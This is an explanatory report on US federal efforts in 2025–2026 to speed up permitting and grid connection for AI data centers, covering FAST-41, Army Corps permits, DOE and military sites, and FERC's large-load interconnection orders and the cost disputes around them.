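Before the order, FAST-41 had little to do with data centers. Of its 85 active projects in fiscal year 2025, 43 were mines, according to the Permitting Council's *FY25 Annual Report to Congress* (2026). The first data center project joined on April 2, 2026. In that project, QTS plans to add two buildings to a campus in Richmond, Virginia, where four already operate. According to the Permitting Council (2026), the company expects to begin construction by January 2028, which could be 21 months after the project joined.

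A much larger project, a 10 GW campus in Ohio, gained FAST-41 coverage in June, according to the Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026). In February, the council's director said the council would also work with a geothermal data center project in California, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Permitting Council Introduces Faster Data Center Permitting Process* (2026). It is too early to tell whether FAST-41 will save these projects time.

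The Army Corps did much less than the Action Plan had recommended. In January 2026 it renewed its nationwide permits for five years and added data centers to the examples in the permit for commercial developments. Data centers could probably use that permit already, because the list of examples was not exhaustive. The Corps kept the half-acre limit and the requirement for advance notice, although commenters had asked it to relax both. The law firm Sidley's *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Reissuance and Modifications* (2026) describes the result as a compromise. The environmental group NRDC's *Army Corps Reissues Fast‑Track Permits That Endanger Streams and Wetlands* overstates the change by calling it a separate pathway for data centers.

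The Corps may still revise the permits further. In March 2026 it asked for suggestions on improving them but proposed no specific changes (SBA Office of Advocacy, *Army Corps of Engineers Asking for Recommendations to Improve Nationwide Permits*, 2026). Lobbyists for AI data centers were among those who asked for wider use of the permits (Willson, *Energy, AI groups call for expanding streamlined water permits*, 2026).

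In September 2025, the White House announced further steps to streamline environmental reviews for data centers and reconsider limits on chemicals used in chipmaking, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Rolls Out New Action Plan to Speed AI Development* (2025). The same month, EPA said it would revise its air rules to let developers start building the parts of a project that emit no pollution before getting an air permit. This could help data centers with their own gas plants, because work on the buildings could begin while the state reviewed the turbines.

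If federal reviews become faster, the order may not be the only cause. The administration had begun loosening NEPA rules across the government months earlier, and in May 2025 the Supreme Court gave agencies more freedom to limit what they study.

### What has happened on federal land

DOE began looking for data center sites while Biden's order was in force. It published a list of 16 possible sites in April 2025, and on the day Trump signed the permitting order it selected four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

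A year later, DOE chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop a $100 billion complex at Paducah, a former uranium enrichment plant. The plans include a 1.8 GW data center, 2 GW of gas generation and 2.6 GW of batteries, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). State regulators must approve the power agreement, and DOE expects construction to finish in 2031. Cleanup of the contaminated site will continue until about 2065. At Savannah River, the contractor Amentum was due to negotiate a lease.

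DOE's largest project is at Portsmouth, another former enrichment plant, in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese company SoftBank, announced the 10 GW campus there in March 2026 with a groundbreaking ceremony. In August OpenAI agreed to lease about 8 GW. But SB Energy applied for permits on more than 1,000 acres of private land nearby, and it was unclear whether the first data centers would be on the federal site, according to Forster (2026), in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*. OpenAI expects the first 800 MW in 2028, with most of the power coming from the existing grid.

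SB Energy had planned to start construction in October. In November it halved the project area in its permit application because of concerns about cultural sites (Forster, 2026, *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations*). The next day, county commissioners approved nonbinding terms with the company (Salley, 2026, *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*).

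In March 2026, the Army conditionally selected the investment firm Carlyle to develop a data center at Fort Bliss in Texas and the data center company CyrusOne to develop one at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. Each project would cost about $2 billion. The developers would pay for everything, and the Army would receive computing capacity in exchange for its land, according to *以土地换算力*, an article by 李 in the Chinese business outlet Wallstreetcn that draws on the *Financial Times*. The Fort Bliss center was planned to open in the fiscal year ending in September 2027 and the Dugway center in 2029. The Air Force has also sought developers for several bases, but most of the newer military projects had no contract when the article appeared.

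In November 2026 the Army offered 25-year leases at nine more bases, with proposals due by January 18, 2027. It will consider proposals for a power plant alone but not for a data center alone, according to *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026). Data center developers are therefore responsible for new generation, as they were under Biden's order, but the power doesn't have to be clean.

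Most of the money announced for these sites is private, and the government mainly contributes land. SB Energy plans to invest $33 billion in gas plants and more than $4 billion in transmission lines in Ohio. OpenAI also said that SB Energy would pay the full cost of grid upgrades for the campus, which was one of Biden's conditions before it was dropped and is now a company promise.

### Whether federal permits are the main delay

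A fair criticism of the order is that it does not address the main causes of delay, which include state approvals, grid connections and the long wait for transformers. Using a nationwide water permit instead of an individual one saves about six and a half months on average, but the data center opens sooner only if the permit was the last thing holding it up.

Much still depends on state decisions, as in Ohio. State regulators there approved two gas plants for data center campuses in November 2026, according to *Ohio approves two large power plants exclusively for data centers* (Zuckerman, 2026). Canary Media's *Ohio OKs gas plant for data centers despite local voter backlash* reported criticism that the state had approved a gas plant over local opposition after blocking renewable projects over similar objections. SB Energy's project at Portsmouth has FAST-41 coverage but still needs a state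 permit to fill streams and wetlands.

The White House argues in *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) that long and complex federal rules can delay critical projects. This argument is more convincing for power lines and pipelines, which may cross federal land and many streams, than for a data center on a private site. The order also covers factories for transformers and turbines, so it could eventually ease the equipment shortage. But a new factory takes years to build, and a faster permit does not provide it with workers or materials.

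Environmental and consumer groups object to the aim itself. Sara Enright of Consumer Reports told FedScoop that there was "no compelling reason to give data centers a free pass" from clean air and water laws. The public also cannot comment on individual projects under a nationwide permit. Josh Smith of the Abundance Institute, which supports faster building, replied that the environmental harm from the Action Plan would probably be "short term" and that it was right to make building easier.

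Smith's reply is weak for gas plants, because they can run for decades. The water permit still excludes projects that would fill more than half an acre of wetland, so the objection to it is weaker than it would have been if the Corps had followed the plan. The smaller project area at Portsmouth also suggests that permit reviews can protect things of value without stopping a project.

Faster federal permits will not settle local disputes either. In August 2026, about three in five US adults opposed new data centers in their area, up sharply from about four months earlier, according to a University of Pennsylvania poll that Cook cites.

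## How did the Energy Department press FERC on connecting data centers, and what did FERC do?

In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright used a rarely invoked power to ask FERC for a national rule on connecting data centers and other large loads to the grid. Instead of writing one, FERC told six grid operators in June 2026 to defend or change their own rules, and it claimed less authority over the connections than Wright had urged. The operators filed their proposals in November, and as of early December FERC had not ruled on them.

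### What section 403 allows

Section 403 of the DOE Organization Act lets the energy secretary propose a rule on matters within FERC's authority. FERC must then "consider and take final action" on it, as the law firm HWG LLP (2025) explains, within reasonable time limits that the secretary sets. That action can be to adopt, modify or reject the proposal, according to REGlobal.

The president has some influence over FERC's commissioners. He picks the chairman, and in February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies, including FERC, to send significant rules to the White House for review. By law he can remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. How much that limit still protects commissioners depends on the Supreme Court's decision in Trump v. Slaughter, a case about the removal of a Federal Trade Commission member that the Court heard in December 2025. Even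 if the president could dismiss commissioners freely, he would need a majority of them to vote for a rule.

### What Wright proposed

In the *Secretary of Energy's Direction that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Initiate Rulemaking* (Department of Energy, 2025), Energy Secretary Chris Wright sent FERC a letter and 14 principles and asked for final action by April 30, 2026. The principles covered new loads, such as data centers, that are above 20 megawatts and connect directly to transmission lines. FERC has had standard procedures for connecting power plants above that size since 2003, but it has none for loads. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) describes the existing rules as a "patchwork" of utility tariffs, special contracts and individual agreements.

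Wright wanted grid planners to study loads and power plants together where practicable, because a data center beside a new plant may need fewer grid upgrades than either would need alone. Developers would pay standard deposits and face penalties for withdrawing, which would discourage speculative requests.

Data centers that agreed to cut their demand when the grid was short of power would get a faster study, possibly within 60 days. For a data center with its own plant, planners would study only the power it wanted to take from the grid or send to it. In Wright's example, a 500-megawatt data center with a 600-megawatt plant might ask to send out 100 megawatts and take nothing. The site would need equipment to keep it within those limits.

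Wright was stricter about existing plants. An owner that wanted to divert a plant's output to a new data center would first have to pay for any upgrades the grid needed to stay reliable without that power. Large loads would also pay 100% of the cost of the network upgrades that the studies assigned to them, although Wright asked whether they should get some of that money back as credits over time.

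### The dispute over federal authority

Wright acknowledged that FERC had historically "not exerted jurisdiction over load interconnections". He argued that it could, because the Federal Power Act puts interstate transmission under FERC and a data center connects to the transmission system to use it. FERC already regulates the connection of power plants on similar reasoning. States would keep their authority over retail sales and where power plants go.

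State regulators reply that a data center is a retail customer, and that the same law leaves retail service, including connecting customers, to them. The comparison with power plants is also imperfect, because a plant usually connects to sell power at wholesale, which FERC regulates, while a data center connects to buy it at retail.

Both sides can draw on New York v. FERC, a 2002 Supreme Court decision. The Court held that FERC's authority over interstate transmission extends to power sent directly to a consumer. But it also allowed FERC not to regulate the transmission part of "bundled" retail service, in which a customer pays one price for power and delivery. Wright's argument is therefore fairly strong on the use of the transmission system and weaker on the terms on which a local utility accepts a customer. In 2025, FERC itself had rejected a large load proposal from Tri-State, a western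 power cooperative, because the proposal went beyond federal jurisdiction.

### FERC's first steps

FERC began with cases that were already before it. On December 18, 2025, it ruled that PJM's rules on co-location were unjust and unreasonable because they did not set out clearly enough how a data center could share a power plant's connection. It had opened that case in February, eight months before Wright's letter. FERC told PJM to offer these data centers several kinds of transmission service, which law firm articles on Mondaq describe:

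- Full network service covers all of the data center's demand. Until the necessary upgrades are ready, PJM can interrupt the supply.
- Firm contract demand service covers a fixed amount, and PJM has no obligation to deliver more.
- Non-firm contract demand service provides power only when the grid has room for it.

For example, a 500-megawatt data center beside a 450-megawatt plant could reserve 50 megawatts and avoid upgrades designed for 500. FERC also adopted a safeguard like Wright's for existing plants. According to Mondaq, their owners must pay for the necessary upgrades and cannot withdraw capacity from the grid until those upgrades are in service.

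On January 14, 2026, FERC approved a process for large loads proposed by SPP, the grid operator for much of the central United States. The process has a 90-day timeline and applies to new loads of at least 50 megawatts, or 10 megawatts on lower-voltage lines. SPP must be able to disconnect these loads remotely, and their demand can't change by more than 20 megawatts a minute. A new power plant gets a faster study if it will serve only such a load and is within two substations of it. In June FERC added an interruptible service that lets large loads connect for up to seven years while they arrange their own generation or wait for upgrades.

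Two weeks before Wright's deadline, FERC announced in its *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026) that it would act by the end of June. It had received more than 3,500 pages of comments and promised a "quick, efficient, and legally durable" response.

### The June 2026 orders

On June 18 FERC issued show cause orders to PJM, SPP, MISO and the grid operators for California, New York and New England. Section 206 of the Federal Power Act lets FERC replace an operator's rules if it finds them unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory. FERC made that finding preliminarily in its order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), and gave PJM 60 days to defend its rules or explain how it would fix them.

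The order covers many of the same subjects as Wright's proposal, but with different terms:

| | DOE's proposal | FERC's order to PJM |
|---|---|---|
| Size of load | Above 20 megawatts | 50 megawatts or more, at above 69 kilovolts |
| Time for a study | Possibly 60 days for flexible loads | 60 to 90 days for all large loads |
| Flexible loads | Faster studies | Interim and partial services, as for co-location |
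| Upgrade costs | The load pays 100% | The utility or supplier serving the load guarantees a minimum payment |
| Federal authority | Covers the connection itself | Covers transmission studies and rates |

FERC also proposed that in every study of a large load, planners consider equipment that lets existing lines carry more power, such as advanced conductors and power flow controls. The proposal would not require anyone to install the equipment. FERC cited the Action Plan in support, so at least one of the plan's grid recommendations has influenced a regulator.

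FERC had practical reasons for avoiding a national rule. Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that the grid operators were at different stages. SPP already had a process for large loads, while PJM had dealt only with co-location. Wright's document was also an early draft, which FERC calls a "pre-proposal", so a national rule would have needed a formal proposal and more comments.

The other reason was legal. Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026) cites analysts who said the orders protect FERC, for now, from lawsuits over the reach of its authority. FERC claimed exclusive authority over how operators study requests for transmission service and over the resulting rates. It left retail terms and the siting of data centers to the states, and wrote that it "need not comprehensively address" the rest of the question. It therefore took no position on Wright's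 central claim that the connection itself is a federal matter.

Wright got much of what he wanted in practice, but not a national standard. The orders do not apply in the Southeast and much of the West, where no grid operator runs the system. In *FERC Moves to Speed Interconnection of Data Centers and Other Large Loads*, the law firm Beveridge & Diamond says it expects the orders to influence those regions anyway. The orders also do not cover most of Texas.

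### Who pays for a grid upgrade

The following example uses invented numbers. A utility's transmission system costs $600 million a year, and its customers split that cost according to their share of peak demand, which totals 9,500 megawatts. A 500-megawatt data center asks to connect, and the utility builds a $200 million upgrade for it. Including financing and depreciation, the upgrade adds $24 million a year to the cost of the system.

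| What happens | Data center pays per year | Other customers pay per year |
|---|---|---|
| No data center and no upgrade | $0 | $600 million |
| The data center pays for the upgrade and its share of the existing grid | $54 million | $570 million |
| All customers share the upgrade, and the data center uses 500 megawatts | $31.2 million | $592.8 million |
| All customers share the upgrade, and the data center uses 250 megawatts | $16 million | $608 million |
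| All customers share the upgrade, and the data center never opens | $0 | $624 million |
| The same, but with a guaranteed minimum payment of $24 million | $24 million | $600 million |

Other customers can gain even when they share the cost of the upgrade, because the data center helps pay for the existing grid. They lose if the data center uses much less power than planned or never opens.

Other customers can also end up paying more when the data center opens as planned, if the upgrade is expensive enough. Buckeye, an Ohio power cooperative, told FERC that about 10 GW of demand growth in Dominion's part of PJM, mostly from data centers, had led to about $12 billion of transmission investment. At that ratio, the data center in the example would need a $600 million upgrade, and other customers would pay about $38 million a year more than before.

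In PJM, a utility's customers normally share the cost of local upgrades for new loads. For the largest regional projects, PJM divides half the cost according to each area's peak demand and half according to how much each area would use the new line. FERC said it did not intend to change the regional methods. It proposed that PJM and the transmission owner sign an agreement with the utility or supplier serving each large load, with a minimum payment and financial security. This would protect customers if a data center never opened, but not necessarily from the cost of an expensive upgrade that it did use. Consumer advocates from five states similarly objected that FERC had failed to address how PJM divides upgrade costs, according to *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026).

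FERC also wants PJM to publish the cost of the local upgrades that large loads require. States need this information because they decide how households and businesses share the transmission costs that FERC approves.

Some data centers already guarantee payments. In March 2026 FERC approved five agreements between Commonwealth Edison, the Chicago utility, and data center developers, according to Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026). The developers had to provide security based on expected costs over an initial term, often ten years. Commissioner Judy Chang warned that individually negotiated deals might not protect customers well enough.

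Technology companies made a broader promise to the White House in the Ratepayer Protection Pledge of March 2026, in which data center developers committed to shield households and other retail customers from higher electricity prices. FERC welcomed the pledge but still proposed binding agreements. Such agreements matter because a company can accept that it should pay for infrastructure and still dispute how much it owes. In Wisconsin, Microsoft, which signed the pledge, said it was "fully committed" to paying for infrastructure but objected to the terms that two affiliated utilities had negotiated without it, according to Utility Dive.

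### Why FERC rejected most of PJM's plan

PJM also has too few power plants. Its capacity auction for 2027–2028 fell 6.6 GW short of what it needed for reliability, according to FERC (2026). In January 2026 the White House and the governors of PJM's 13 states called for a special auction to pay for new plants. They wanted the cost charged to companies supplying power to new data centers, if those data centers had neither obtained new capacity nor agreed to cut their demand.

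In September, FERC approved only part of PJM's plan for this purchase because of concerns about how PJM would divide the cost, and PJM delayed the purchase (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). DOE then urged PJM to make large new users pay for the generation they need (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers*). By November, utilities had lowered their forecasts so much that the purchase could shrink from 6,800 megawatts to 630 (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). If PJM had bought the full amount, someone would have had to pay for plants that data centers might never need.

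PJM's second plan would have connected data centers before there was enough generation for them, but cut power to new large loads during shortages if they had not brought matching new capacity. On October 9, 2026, FERC accepted PJM's definition of a large load and a registry of such loads but rejected the rest, finding that the plan intruded on state jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

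Both objections have some force. States are mainly responsible for making sure retail customers have enough generating capacity, as the D.C. Circuit had held a month earlier in the Campbell case. PJM's plan would have determined which of those customers lost power when capacity ran short. It could also have treated two data centers differently because one had paid for a new plant, even if both put the same strain on the grid. The interruptible services that FERC supports are voluntary, and a data center accepts the risk of losing power in return for a faster or cheaper connection.

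The decision leaves PJM with few ways to limit demand. FERC had already denied a request from PJM's independent market monitor to let PJM reject large loads it could not serve reliably, according to RTO Insider.

### The November filings and FERC's next decisions

FERC extended the deadline for answering the June orders to mid-November. All six grid operators filed proposals between November 13 and 19, according to Gayed's *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (2026).

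*Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM proposed to study large loads and power plants together in a one-year review, while other operators focused on flexible demand, rules for data centers that bring their own capacity, and clearer costs. SPP was further along because FERC had approved its main process in January. Any operator that wants to require new capacity from data centers may face the objections FERC raised against PJM in October.

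PJM's proposal follows Wright's principle of studying loads and plants together, but it would take at least four times as long as the 60 to 90 days FERC suggested for loads. An association of corporate energy buyers argues that it would delay both new plants and new customers (Miller 2026, *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*). But there is a good case for joint studies. Eolian, an energy developer, told FERC that a PJM study had ignored expected demand nearby and assigned its project costly upgrades. The project, which could have served that demand, did not go ahead.

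The operators filed under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, which normally gives FERC 60 days to respond. The first decisions are therefore due between about January 12 and 18, 2027, unless an operator asked for a later starting date or FERC asks for more information. FERC can also let a proposal take effect while still examining it. It must also rule on separate reliability proposals for computing loads, filed in November by PJM and NERC, which sets grid reliability standards (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

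If an operator's changes fall short, FERC can write the rules itself under section 206. Commissioner David LaCerte promised in June that it would, "not as a threat, but as a statement of duty" (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). States could challenge such a final order in court, and judges might then have to settle the question of authority that FERC avoided in June.
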